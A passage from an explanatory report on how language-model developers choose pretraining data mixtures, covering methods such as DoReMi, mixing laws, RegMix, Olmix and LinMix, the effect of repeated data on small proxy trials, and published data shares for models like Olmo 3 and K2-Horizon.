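4. Average the weights over all steps, discard the proxy and train the large model on the averaged mix.

Suppose two domains each have a weight of 0.5, and their excess losses are 0.3 and 0.1. After one update, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. If the gap stayed the same for ten updates, the first domain's weight would reach 0.88, but the gap normally shrinks as the proxy learns more from that domain.

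Subtracting the reference loss keeps the procedure from giving text more weight just because it is unpredictable. Both models have a high loss on a list of random serial numbers, so its excess loss is small. Very easy text also has a small excess loss, because the proxy soon predicts it well.

Xie and colleagues ran DoReMi on the Pile with a reference model and a proxy of 280 million parameters each, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the resulting mix. Its average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the default mix, and it reached that model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8 percent as much computation as training the large one. The table shows some of the weights. The researchers count them in tokens from their own tokenizer, so the default weights differ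 from the byte shares that Gao and colleagues published.

| Domain of the Pile | Default weight | DoReMi weight |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| arXiv papers | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The last four domains, which hold much of the Pile's code and mathematics, fell from 26 percent of the mix to under 4 percent. The five tasks test answering factual questions, reading, and predicting the last word of a passage, so they would not show a loss of skill at programming or arithmetic. But the model also predicted held-out text better in all 22 domains, including GitHub. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that the extra text from the domains in between helps the model in every domain.

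The weights are less stable than the gain suggests. When Xie and colleagues used a proxy with 1 billion parameters, most of the extra weight went to OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) instead of Pile-CC. On the dataset behind GLaM, which has only eight domains, a model trained on DoReMi's mix did about as well as one trained with equal weights. After a second round, which used the first round's weights to train the reference model, accuracy matched that achieved with weights Google had tuned on the test tasks.

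### Mixing laws

DoReMi produces one mix and doesn't predict how well any other would work. A mixing law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its mix. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, propose

*L*ᵢ(*r*) = *c*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ exp(Σⱼ *t*ᵢⱼ *r*ⱼ)

where

- *L*ᵢ(*r*) is the loss on held-out text from domain *i* after training on the mix *r*;
- *r*ⱼ is the weight of training domain *j*, and all the weights add up to one;
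- *c*ᵢ is the part of the loss that no change of mix can remove;
- *k*ᵢ is a positive number that sets the size of the part that the mix can change;
- *t*ᵢⱼ is the effect of training on domain *j* on the loss in domain *i*. A negative value means that the training helps, and a positive value means that it hurts.

The numbers *c*, *k* and *t* come from fitting the formula to test runs, and they hold for one model size and one token budget. Returns diminish because the formula is exponential. If *t* is −3, each additional 10 percentage points of that domain removes about 26 percent of the remaining reducible loss.

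Ye and colleagues derived this formula by training models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixes of GitHub code and web pages. After they subtracted a constant from the loss, its logarithm fell linearly as a domain's weight rose. They then tested four ways of extending the formula to three domains (code, web pages and books), fitting each version on 24 mixes and predicting the losses for 8 others. The version above was off by 0.037 on average for code and by less than 0.01 for books and web pages. A guess halfway between the highest and lowest losses would have been off by 0.88 for code and about 0.1 for the other two.

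The fitted values of *t* also give some evidence on how domains affect one another. In a five-domain version of the Pile, most pairs of domains had little effect on each other, and performance on a domain depended mainly on training text from that domain. At a fixed budget, training on dialogue lowered loss on internet text, while training on symbolic text (code and mathematics) raised loss on prose.

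### A worked example

In an invented case, a mix contains only web pages, with weight *w*, and code, with weight 1 − *w*. Test runs have given these two laws:

web loss = 2.0 + exp(−*w*)

code loss = 0.8 + exp(−3(1 − *w*))

Neither domain affects the other's loss here, so the two cross terms *t* are zero. The developer wants the lowest mean of the two losses, which is

1.4 + ½ [exp(−*w*) + exp(−3(1 − *w*))]

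Where the mean loss is lowest, a small shift from web pages to code lowers the code loss by as much as it raises the web loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(−*w*) = 3 exp(−3(1 − *w*)), so *w* = (3 − ln 3)/4, or about 0.475. The mean loss is then about 1.81, compared with 2.08 for web pages alone and 1.92 for code alone.

The loss curve is very flat near its minimum. An even split has a mean loss only 0.0004 higher than the optimum, so missing the best mix by a few percentage points barely raises the loss. This may be one reason methods that recommend quite different mixes often produce similar models.

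Changing the goal has a much larger effect. Suppose the code loss counts for a fraction *s* of the total and the web loss for 1 − *s*. The best web weight is then (3 + ln((1 − *s*)/(3*s*)))/4, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

| Weight given to code loss | Best share of web pages | Web loss | Code loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 2.37 | 1.80 |
| 25% | 75% | 2.47 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.62 | 1.01 |
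| 75% | 20% | 2.82 | 0.89 |

If the code loss counts for less than about 11 percent, the best mix contains no code. The best mix differs between rows only because the developer cares more or less about predicting code. The two laws are the same in every row, and so is the value of code as training text.

The best mix also depends on transfer between domains. If training on code also helped with web pages (*t* = −0.5 instead of 0), the plain mean would be lowest at 20 percent web pages. A developer who wrongly assumed no transfer would use far too little code.

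### Extending the laws to larger models

Fitting a mixing law directly would require dozens of full-size training runs, so Ye and colleagues trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixes for 30 billion tokens each. For each mix, they extrapolated the loss to more training steps with one curve and to a larger model with another. They then fitted the mixing law to these predicted losses and used it to search for the best mix.

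Ye and colleagues used this method to choose a mix of RedPajama, an open collection of web pages, code, books and papers, for a model with 1 billion parameters. The model matched the default mix's result after 73 percent of the steps. After 100 billion tokens, it was about as good as a model trained 48 percent longer on the default mix. It also had a lower loss than models trained on mixes from DoReMi and DoGE, a related method. The test text came from the Pile, the same text they had optimized their mix for, while DoReMi does not take the test set into account.

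Other researchers include model size in the formula. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits such formulas on small models and checks the predictions on larger ones of up to 3 billion parameters. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) tests its mixes on models of up to 55 billion parameters, with 1.2 billion active per token. Extrapolation can still fail, and *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) examines how repeated data contributes.

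A formula can also be fitted badly. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that existing mixing methods all minimize average loss under some assumed relation between loss and mix. The methods gave inconsistent results because they set its parameters inaccurately. Aioli's method estimates these parameters during the large model's own training and adjusts the mix as it goes.

### Regression on many small runs

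RegMix replaces the formula with a general-purpose prediction program. Liu and colleagues used it on 17 domains of the Pile:

1. Draw 512 random mixes, spread widely around the domains' natural proportions.
2. Train a model with 1 million parameters on each mix for 1 billion tokens, and measure its loss on held-out web pages.
3. Fit a regression that predicts this loss from the domain weights. The researchers used LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.
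4. Predict the loss for a very large number of new random mixes, which takes less than ten seconds of processor time per million.
5. Average the 100 mixes with the lowest predicted loss, and train the large model on the result.

The method assumes that mixes keep the same order from best to worst when models get larger. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters on other mixes. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order was 0.97, where 1 means a perfect match. With a plain linear regression it was 0.88.

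The RegMix paper compared mixes by training 1-billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens. RegMix's mix averaged 47.3 percent on 14 benchmarks, compared with 46.8 for DoReMi's and 45.1 for the weights that Gao and colleagues had set by hand for the Pile. RegMix used about a tenth of DoReMi's computation. But a model trained only on web pages also scored 46.8, so most of the improvement over the hand-set mix came from using more web text, and RegMix's regression added half a point.

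The 14 benchmarks test reading, common sense and school science, which probably helps explain why web pages did so well. None requires the model to write a program or solve an arithmetic problem. Liu and colleagues chose loss on web pages as the target because it tracked benchmark scores most closely, though they had expected loss on Wikipedia to do so.

### Which details matter

Developers of these methods make different choices about many details and rarely explain them. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these choices during the development of Olmo 3. Most of the experiments divided DCLM's web text into 24 topics, used proxy models with 30 million parameters, and checked the resulting mixes by training models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They measured average bits per byte on the correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, code and general questions.

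Very small proxies were unreliable. The rank correlation with the large models was 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters and about 0.9 for those with 15 million or more. This seems to contradict RegMix, but Chen, Murray and colleagues looked at its public code and found that its "1M" models were closer to 15 million parameters. (Liu and colleagues leave out the parameters that represent individual tokens, which make up much of a small model.)

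The number of proxy runs needed grows with the number of domains. For *m* domains, Chen, Murray and colleagues recommend at least 3(*m* + 1) runs, which is 75 for their 24 topics. The best type of regression depends on the number of runs. With 75 or more, the exponential law predicted unseen mixes best, while LightGBM needed more than 118 to fit well. This partly explains why developers of earlier methods each reported a different regression as best. Fitting a separate law for each task also helped, giving an average of 0.765 bits per byte compared with 0.774 for a single law fitted to the average across tasks.

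Earlier methods also ignored how much text is available. Olmix limits the weight of domain *j* to

*p*ⱼ ≤ *k* *N*ⱼ ÷ *R*

where *N*ⱼ is the domain's unique tokens, *R* is the token budget and *k* is the highest number of epochs allowed. With the hypothetical developer's budget and a limit of four epochs, code can make up at most 40 percent of the mix and mathematics at most 8 percent. The limit belongs in the final search. When the researchers also imposed it on the proxy runs, those runs covered a narrower range of mixes, and the final model was worse. As they loosened the limit, the weight of web pages on software development rose and that of pages on literature fell. Under a tight limit, then, part of literature's weight is there only because the better text has run out.

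The mix with the best predicted score did not perform best in practice, because its prediction partly reflected noise in the small runs. Adding a penalty for moving away from the domains' natural proportions produced better large models.

### Reusing an old mix

Developers keep adding, removing and revising datasets while they work on a model, and each change can make the old mix obsolete. Olmix avoids starting over by keeping the ratios among unchanged domains and treating them as one combined domain. Suppose three domains have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the developer adds a fourth. New proxy runs only have to find the split between the original three combined and the fourth. If that split is 0.4 to 0.6, the new mix is 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6.

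Chen, Murray and colleagues tested this on five updates. They began with the 24 web topics, added code in 15 programming languages and six other sources, revised one source, removed another, and divided a collection of scientific PDFs by topic, ending with 64 domains. Recomputing the whole mix each time took 832 proxy runs, while reusing old ratios took 216, or 74 percent fewer. Compared with sampling in proportion to size, reusing ratios improved average bits per byte by 11.6 percent, and full recomputation improved it by 12.2 percent.

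Size-proportional sampling gives little weight to small technical datasets, but the tasks include a lot of code and mathematics. Much of the 11.6 percent therefore probably comes from giving technical text more weight overall, which an experienced developer might have done by hand.

Reuse works less well when old and new domains help with the same tasks. Adding the code datasets, for instance, changes the best weight for web pages about software development, because both kinds of text help a model learn programming. Recomputing that weight too, while reusing most of the others, raised the gain to 12.0 percent and took 272 runs.

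### Marin's 200 buckets

Datakit, Marin's data pipeline, applies regression to a full-size collection. According to Held, Marin's 25.25 trillion tokens come from 152 open datasets. Many of them overlap, and they range in scope from the whole web to a narrow set of programming questions, so a dataset's name is a poor guide to what a model would learn from it.

Datakit removes 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates across the whole collection and regroups the documents. One model assigns each document to one of 40 topics, and another places it in one of five quality bands. This makes 200 buckets, each with its own weight in the mix. A regression fitted to just over 1,000 small training runs then predicts benchmark performance from the 200 weights. Olmix's rule would call for at least 603 runs.

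Because the buckets separate quality levels, the regression also partly acts as a filter. Unlike a fixed threshold, it can give a low-quality band a small weight and repeat a high-quality one if the small runs suggest that this helps. A band might also be worth including for one topic but not for another. However, the regression has many more weights to estimate from noisy runs, and random mixes provide little information about any one of them.

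### A linear model

*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) argues that the problem comes from how researchers choose the test mixes. RegMix and Olmix draw them at random around the natural proportions. With hundreds of domains, most of these mixes are nearly alike, and so are the models trained on them. This makes it hard to tell which domain caused a small difference in score.

LinMix makes the test mixes as different as possible. Each domain has a cap, set by how much of its text is available. The program puts the domains in random order and fills each one to its cap until the budget runs out. With five domains capped at 40 percent each, a run in the order A, B, C, D, E trains on 40 percent A, 40 percent B and 20 percent C. The next run uses the reverse order and gets 40 percent E, 40 percent D and 20 percent C. Across many runs, nearly every domain is either at its cap or absent.

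A linear regression is then enough. It gives each domain one coefficient, which measures how much more or less useful the domain is than average. To build the final mix, the developer fills each domain to its cap, starting with the domain that has the highest coefficient and working down until the budget is used up. If returns diminish strongly, the developer can use a curved version that spreads the budget over more of the useful domains.

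Baniecki and colleagues compared the methods on models with 1 billion parameters. With 24 domains, the differences were small, with LinMix scoring 51.0 percent on ARC and RegMix 49.6. Using 288 domains barely changed LinMix's ARC score, which rose to 51.1 percent, but lowered the score of RegMix, the older method, to 44.9. On HellaSwag, the finer domains raised LinMix's score from 56.8 to 61.5 percent.

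They then added mathematics and 15 programming languages to the web topics and trained models with 4 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent. MBPP is a set of short Python problems. The natural mix includes each part of the data in proportion to its size.

| Method | HellaSwag | MBPP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 63.2 | 30.4 | 21.4 |
| RegMix | 65.9 | 30.4 | 13.5 |
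| Olmix | 66.7 | 30.2 | 29.4 |
| LinMix | 69.6 | 44.4 | 33.7 |

LinMix beats the next-best score by 14 points on MBPP (a relative gain of 46 percent) and by 4.3 points on GSM8K (about 14 percent). Each method had only one large training run per target, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. More importantly, Baniecki and colleagues optimized a separate mix for each benchmark, so each method's three scores come from three different models. The table doesn't show that any single mix would produce all of LinMix's gains.

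### The choice of target

As one would expect, the LinMix mix for HellaSwag lowers the weights of code and mathematics, the one for MBPP raises programming languages and pages about software, and the one for GSM8K raises mathematics and science. This illustrates the main objection to all of these methods, which is that they find a good mix for losses or benchmarks that someone chose based on what they want the model to be good at. Chen and colleagues' survey lists poor transfer between targets and validation sets among the field's open problems.

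Optimizing a mix for a narrow target can produce proportions that few developers would choose by hand. With 24 web topics and HellaSwag as the target, the basic version of LinMix gave four topics the maximum share allowed: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. Text about bodies and household activities may well help a model with the everyday scenes in HellaSwag. FineWeb, by contrast, excludes known adult sites.

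Averaging over many tasks or domains broadens the target but does not make it neutral. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that researchers typically give the loss on every domain equal weight. On the Pile, a collection of Enron emails would then count as much as the web. The result also depends on how the data is divided. If code is one domain among ten, it counts for 10 percent of an equal average, but if it is split into 15 languages, it makes up 15 of 24 domains and counts for 62.5 percent. Olmix averages over tasks instead, but it treats each programming language in its coding tests as a separate task, which raises the weight of code in the same way.

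DoReMi uses no benchmarks, but its goal of reducing the worst excess loss still depends on the list of domains. It starts with equal weights for every domain, so splitting code into 15 domains would give code 15 starting shares instead of one.

Defenders of these methods can reply that choosing weights by hand also reflects someone's preferences, usually without recording them. Others can criticize a stated target. If a method fits a separate law for each task or domain, as *Olmix* and *Data Mixing Laws* do, a developer can also change the importance of code and recalculate the mix without training another proxy. But this works only for abilities that someone measured in the proxy runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an optimized mix may leave some domains underrepresented, and that the model may then perform poorly or give biased results in those areas.

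## Do mixes chosen in small experiments hold in large runs?

Developers who choose a mix with proxy models assume it will also work well for a larger model and a longer run. This assumption can fail because a long run repeats scarce text more often, the best weights may depend on scale, and small models give noisy results. Repetition is the best documented of these problems.

Suppose a developer has 20 billion unique tokens of mathematics and gives mathematics a weight of 5 percent. A trial run of 1 billion tokens uses 50 million tokens of mathematics and repeats none of them. At the same weight, a full run of 10 trillion tokens uses 500 billion, so the model trains on the whole collection 25 times. The trial therefore measures the value of fresh mathematics, but 96 percent of the mathematics in the full run is repeated.

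### How fast repeated text loses value

The best-known estimate comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, who in 2023 studied models trained on a single dataset that repeats in full. They found that up to about 4 epochs do almost no harm compared with fresh text, that useful gains continue to about 16, and that they end at around 40, according to Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. Both groups use a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

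effective tokens = *U* × [1 + *R*(1 − exp(−(*r* − 1)/*R*))]

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, *r* is the number of passes, and *R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly further passes lose value. Early passes count almost fully, but the effective number of tokens cannot exceed (1 + *R*) × *U*. If *R* were 15, for example, 4 passes would be worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, and 25 passes would be worth 13. The 500 billion tokens of mathematics in the full run would then be worth about 260 billion fresh tokens.

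*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that too many passes over the same data can make a model worse, which this formula does not allow for. Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With more passes, the loss on held-out text first fell and then rose, because the models were overfitting, or memorizing the training text at the expense of general patterns. The paper points out that Muennighoff and colleagues saw this too, but left out most of the overfitted runs when they fitted the formula.

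Developers can delay overfitting with regularization, which covers methods that make memorizing harder. One is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. When they tuned weight decay and learning rate, the best number of passes was 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones.

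*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) reports a much higher best number of passes over the data. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1 billion unique tokens, smaller batches raised it from 8 to 20. A batch is the text a model processes before each update of its parameters, and small batches make the updates noisier, which probably hinders memorizing. Min then regrouped the documents into new training sequences on every pass and regularized the parameters that represent individual tokens, which raised the number to 32. For a model with 153 million parameters, the same changes raised it from 40 to 112 and then to 240. Training with small batches takes longer because it requires many more updates, one after another. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years to get close to its best result.

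How much repetition a model tolerates also depends on its architecture. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many subnetworks but use only a few for each token. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared them with ordinary (dense) models that use the same number of parameters per token. At the smallest size, dense models could repeat their data about 8 times with little damage. Mixtures of experts began to suffer at 4 passes, and by 32 they had lost their initial advantage and were worse than the dense models. The damage depended on the total number of parameters, including those idle for a given token. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped a great deal, but no method fully matched training on fresh text. A developer who tests a mix on a small dense proxy may therefore overestimate how much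 repetition a large mixture of experts can take.

### Repeating one domain of a mix

In most real mixes, only the scarce domains repeat. In more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, Sedova and colleagues mixed a limited amount of German, mathematics or other scarce text with web pages that never ran out. The loss on the scarce domain was often lowest after as many as 15 to 20 passes over its text, far more than the usual limit of 4. They attribute this to the fresh web text, which keeps the model learning and limits overfitting. The best number of passes rose with the length of the run and fell with the size of the model, so the results don't show whether 25 passes over mathematics would be too many for a very large model.

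The evidence looks less favorable for code. Jha and colleagues mixed repeated code with fresh web pages and found that the web pages did not reduce the damage from repetition. Loss on code rose with repetition in the same way whatever code's weight in the mix. Fresh web pages did reduce the damage from repeating scientific papers, perhaps because papers resemble web text more than code does.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Jha and colleagues keep the amount of code in training constant and compare repeated code with fresh code. Sedova and colleagues keep the unique text constant and look for the best number of passes over it. A tenth pass over a code collection can be worse than new code but still better than using more web pages instead. A developer who has run out of new code can only choose between repeating the old code and adding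 web pages.

Choosing a mix with a formula that ignores repetition can waste most of the training tokens. Sedova and colleagues fitted one formula that discounts repeated tokens and another, from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, that counts them as new. They compared the mix each formula recommended with the best mix they had found by experiment. Mixes from the formula that ignores repetition wasted a median of 88 percent of the training tokens, meaning the best mix reached the same loss with 12 percent as many tokens. The median fell to 26 percent with the formula that discounts repetition.

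### Matching the number of passes

*Repetition Mismatch* isolates the effect of repetition on small trials. The researchers mixed FineWeb pages, which never repeated, with a small collection of high-quality text. This was either WikiText, about 117 million tokens of selected Wikipedia articles, or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts from PubMed. They trained models of five sizes, from 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters, on five budgets from about 234 million to 3.74 billion tokens. For each size and budget, they varied the mix in steps of 5 percentage points to find the one with the lowest loss on held-out high-quality text.

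They then repeated the search with a correction. If a trial was one-sixteenth as long as the full run, they also cut the high-quality collection to one-sixteenth of its documents, so every mix in the trial repeated that text as often as it would in the full run. The table shows the best share of web pages for the largest model with WikiText.

| Training tokens | Full WikiText collection | Collection cut to match |
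|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 0% | 95% |
| 468 million | 30% | 95% |
| 935 million | 70% | 85% |
| 1.87 billion | 70% | 85% |
| 3.74 billion (full run) | 85% | 85% |

In the shortest uncorrected trial, the best mix was pure WikiText, which the model read twice. With the same mix in the full run, the model would read WikiText 32 times. The uncorrected trial's estimate of the best share of web pages was therefore off by 85 percentage points, compared with 10 for the corrected trial. With PubMed, the error was 70 points without the correction and 15 with it.

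Developers can also avoid the error by running uncorrected trials of several lengths and extending the trend. For the largest model with WikiText, a straight line through the two shortest trials missed by only 9 points. But for each mix tested, those two trials together used 19 percent as many tokens as the full run, compared with 6 percent for one corrected trial. The correction's main benefit is that it uses about two-thirds fewer tokens. Lines through three or four trials were more accurate still, but they used 44 and 94 percent as many tokens as the full run.

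When the researchers mixed FineWeb with both high-quality collections at once, one corrected trial was no longer enough to find the best mix. For a model with 757 million parameters, they would have chosen 85 percent web pages based on that trial, but the best share was 65 percent. They found the best share by using two corrected trials of different lengths together.

The correction also failed for the smallest model. On WikiText, the error was 55 points with the correction and 25 without it. Small models need to see high-quality text many times, and the reduced collection gave them too little of it to learn from. The developer with 20 billion tokens of mathematics would face this problem. A trial of 1 billion tokens is one ten-thousandth of the full run, so it could use only 2 million tokens of mathematics, less than a third of the smallest WikiText sample in the experiment. A trial of 100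 billion tokens could use 200 million.

Each comparison used the same model size for the trial and the full run, so the correction accounts only for run length. The best mix also depended heavily on model size. In the full run with WikiText, the best share of web pages was 25 percent for the 30-million-parameter model, 65 percent for the 124-million-parameter model, and 85 percent for the largest. A developer who used the smallest model as a proxy for the largest would choose far too much WikiText, even with the full budget and the right number of passes.

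The experiment probably exaggerates the error in an ordinary mix, because the test text contained no web pages. Training on web text improved the result only if it helped the model predict WikiText or PubMed, so short trials favored pure high-quality text. The researchers measured only loss, so they don't know whether the same mixes would be best on benchmarks.

### Do the best weights shift with scale?

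Even without repetition, the best mix could change as a run gets longer, because some domains run out of useful new information sooner than others. *AutoScale* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each domain adds a term β*N*^(−γ) to the loss, where *N* is the number of training tokens from that domain and β sets the size of the term. A higher γ means that the domain's benefit runs out sooner. In the best split, an extra token from any domain would lower the loss by the same amount, so βγ*N*^(−γ−1) is the same for every domain.

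Suppose γ is 1 for an encyclopedia and 0.25 for web pages, and the best mix for a short run is half encyclopedia and half web pages. If a longer run uses ten times as many web tokens, the best amount of encyclopedia text grows only 4.2 times, so its share falls to 30 percent. AutoScale finds the best mixes for two small budgets and extends the trend to a large one. For a 774-million-parameter model, Wikipedia and scientific papers got high weights at small budgets, and ordinary web pages got more weight as the budget grew.

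Kang and colleagues also tested two of these mixes directly. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token, where lower is better.

| Mix | Trained on 0.3 billion tokens | Trained on 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| Tuned for 0.3 billion | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| Tuned for 1.2 billion | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each tuned mix beats the other at its own budget, but by only about 0.004 nats per token. The mix tuned for the other budget still achieves about nine-tenths of the improvement over equal weights. In *Repetition Mismatch*, loss varied by up to 0.0085 nats between runs that differed only in their random seed. The comparison is rough because the models and test texts were different, but a reversal this small could be due to chance.

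Later tests have given conflicting results on whether the best mix changes with scale. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* found evidence that it does. It fitted a formula to small runs and used it to predict the best mix for a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. That mix beat the one the formula recommended for 122 million parameters and 10 billion tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* compares the two assumptions. In its additive law, the loss is a constant plus separate terms for the mix, the model's size and the number of training tokens, so the best mix is the same at every scale. In its joint law, the mix also changes how much the model gains from more parameters or tokens, so the best mix can shift. The paper fitted both laws to language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models of 3 and 7 billion. The simpler additive law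 predicted the loss more accurately in five of seven domains. In tests with models trained on text and images, mixes from the two laws worked about equally well.

Other studies find that the ranking of mixes is similar in small and large models. *Domain2Vec* (2025) combines web pages and a second text collection in proportions that vary in steps of 20 percentage points. The ranking on each test set hardly changed between models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, although it differed widely between test sets. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) reanalyzes RegMix's data and finds that a simple formula fitted to its smallest models recovers most of the ranking at larger sizes. The estimate for 1 billion parameters is less certain because it rests on only 64 mixes.

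The best mix can shift modestly with scale even when the ranking of mixes is stable, because a rank correlation covers good and bad mixes alike, and most pairs are easy to put in order. Testing mixes in steps of 20 percentage points would also miss a shift of 5. Loss is often nearly flat around the best mix, so a shift of that size usually raises loss only slightly. There is therefore only weak evidence that scale alone makes a mix chosen in small experiments much worse, but strong evidence that a change in how often data is repeated can do so.

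Rankings also transfer better for simple targets. In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025), every proxy predicted which of 55 mixes would give a larger model the lowest loss on web pages. But proxies with 70 million parameters or short training runs were much less accurate at ranking the mixes on three different average losses at once.

### Noisy scores and their substitutes

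Small proxies solve so few problems on hard benchmarks that chance can reverse the order of two mixes. A proxy that solves 2 percent of HumanEval problems on average could easily score lower than one that solves 1 percent. Chen, Murray and colleagues therefore compared their proxies by bits per byte on the correct answers.

Improvements in loss often carry over to benchmarks. Kim and colleagues chose their training settings by loss alone. Their best group of models, with predictions averaged, scored 9 percent higher on three easy benchmarks than their best single model without extra regularization.

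Loss is a poor substitute for benchmark scores when researchers measure it on the wrong text. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* compared two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 150 billion tokens. One used the mix with the lowest predicted average loss over the training domains. The other used the mix with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality text for training assistants. The first model had the lower average loss but scored 32 percent on MMLU, compared with 37 percent for the second. Both scored 72 percent on HellaSwag.

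An average can also hide poor performance in one domain. At 3 billion training tokens, AutoScale's mix had the lowest average perplexity of the six mixes Kang and colleagues compared, but the highest perplexity on GitHub code, at 7.5, compared with 6.1 for the RegMix mix. None of the study's benchmarks tested programming, so the benchmark scores did not reflect this weakness.

Even bits per byte on correct answers can mislead for tasks with long solutions. The measure uses one human-written solution, and a model may assign that solution a low probability but write a different program that works. It also scores each token given the correct preceding tokens, whereas a model solving a problem by itself has to continue from its own earlier steps, and one early mistake can make the rest wrong. A mix that helps a model predict each line of a proof or program may therefore do less to help it write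 a complete and correct one.

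## What do developers say about the mixes they use now?

Developers differ widely in how much they reveal about their training text. A few projects publish the text itself, along with the weight given to each source. Many others release a model's parameters but only partly describe its data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have the strongest models, name only broad kinds of data.

### Projects that publish their data

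Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3's training data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished model. They published the pool of 9.3 trillion cleaned tokens and the 5.9 trillion they prepared for pretraining, so anyone can see how much of each source they used. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a successor trained on a similar amount, 6 trillion tokens.

Marin publishes its list of datasets, its processing code and the results of its proxy runs, but not its own copy of the data. Anyone who wants to repeat the work has to download each dataset from its original source. Held explains that this leaves the creators in control of their data but makes the work somewhat harder to reproduce. One of the code datasets, for example, shrinks a little whenever programmers ask its maintainers to remove their code.

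The largest of these projects is K2-Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Four of the models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, including roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text written by other language models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) explains how the team chose among three candidate mixes. In trial models with 1.5 billion parameters, a mix with a lot of instruction-style text averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, and a mix with more web pages averaged 36.6. The team then fitted scaling laws to small runs to predict the scores of a model with 31.2 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. At that size, the web-heavy mix was predicted to score higher, with 57.4 against 55.1 for the instruction-heavy mix.

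The team chose the web-heavy mix, arguing that instruction-style text helps quickly but soon stops adding much, while web text is varied enough to keep helping a larger model. However, the prediction is for runs about 340 times as long as the longest run it was based on, and the team did not test it by training large models on the other two mixes.

### Open weights with partial descriptions

Among developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Nvidia reveals the most about its data mix. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, and divides its training data into 19 categories. Filtered and synthetic web text made up about 49 percent of the first 15 trillion tokens and about 38 percent of the last 5 trillion. Nvidia also released the datasets it had added since its previous model.

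Other reports name the kinds of text used but don't give their shares. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents among more than 32 trillion tokens, and calls mathematics and code "core components". *Motif 3* (2026) describes a run of 12.5 trillion tokens that began with 19 datasets and ended with 57. Its developers adjusted the datasets' weights continuously.

The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights and code for Kimi K3 but not the training datasets. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot described only how it collects them. Alibaba has also only partly described the data for its Qwen models. *Olmo Hybrid* puts Qwen 3's training at 36 trillion tokens, six times as many as Olmo Hybrid's.

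### Published shares

The table compares Olmo 3 with the web-heavy candidate mix for K2-Horizon. The final K2-Horizon mix for most of the models has about four percentage points less data from web pages than that candidate, and correspondingly more mathematics and text in languages other than English.

| Share of training tokens | Olmo 3, pretraining | Olmo 3, mid-training | K2-Horizon, pretraining |
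|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 27.4% | 36.8% |
| Scientific papers and other PDFs | 14.4% | 5.0% | – |
| Code | 6.9% | 20.0% | 13.4% |
| Synthetic text about code | – | – | 11.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 19.2% | 12.7% |
| Questions, answers and instructions | – | 20.0% | 4.1% |
| Reasoning and other synthetic behavior | – | 8.3% | 16.4% |
| Languages other than English | – | – | 5.0% |

A dash means the developer has no separate category for that kind of text, though the model may still have been trained on it under another heading. The contents of a category also differ between developers. K2-Horizon's web category includes rewritten pages and questions generated from them, which Olmo 3's developers count separately. About three-quarters of the tokens that the K2 team took from Nvidia's web datasets are synthetic.

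The shares of code are just as hard to compare. Code makes up 13.4 percent of K2-Horizon's mix if only source code is counted, but 25 percent if synthetic text about code is included. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has two tables for the same training run, one by language and one by kind of content. For the second stage of training, the language table lists code as 7.4 percent of the mix and the content table lists it as 18.8 percent. The larger figure probably includes documents that explain programs in ordinary language.

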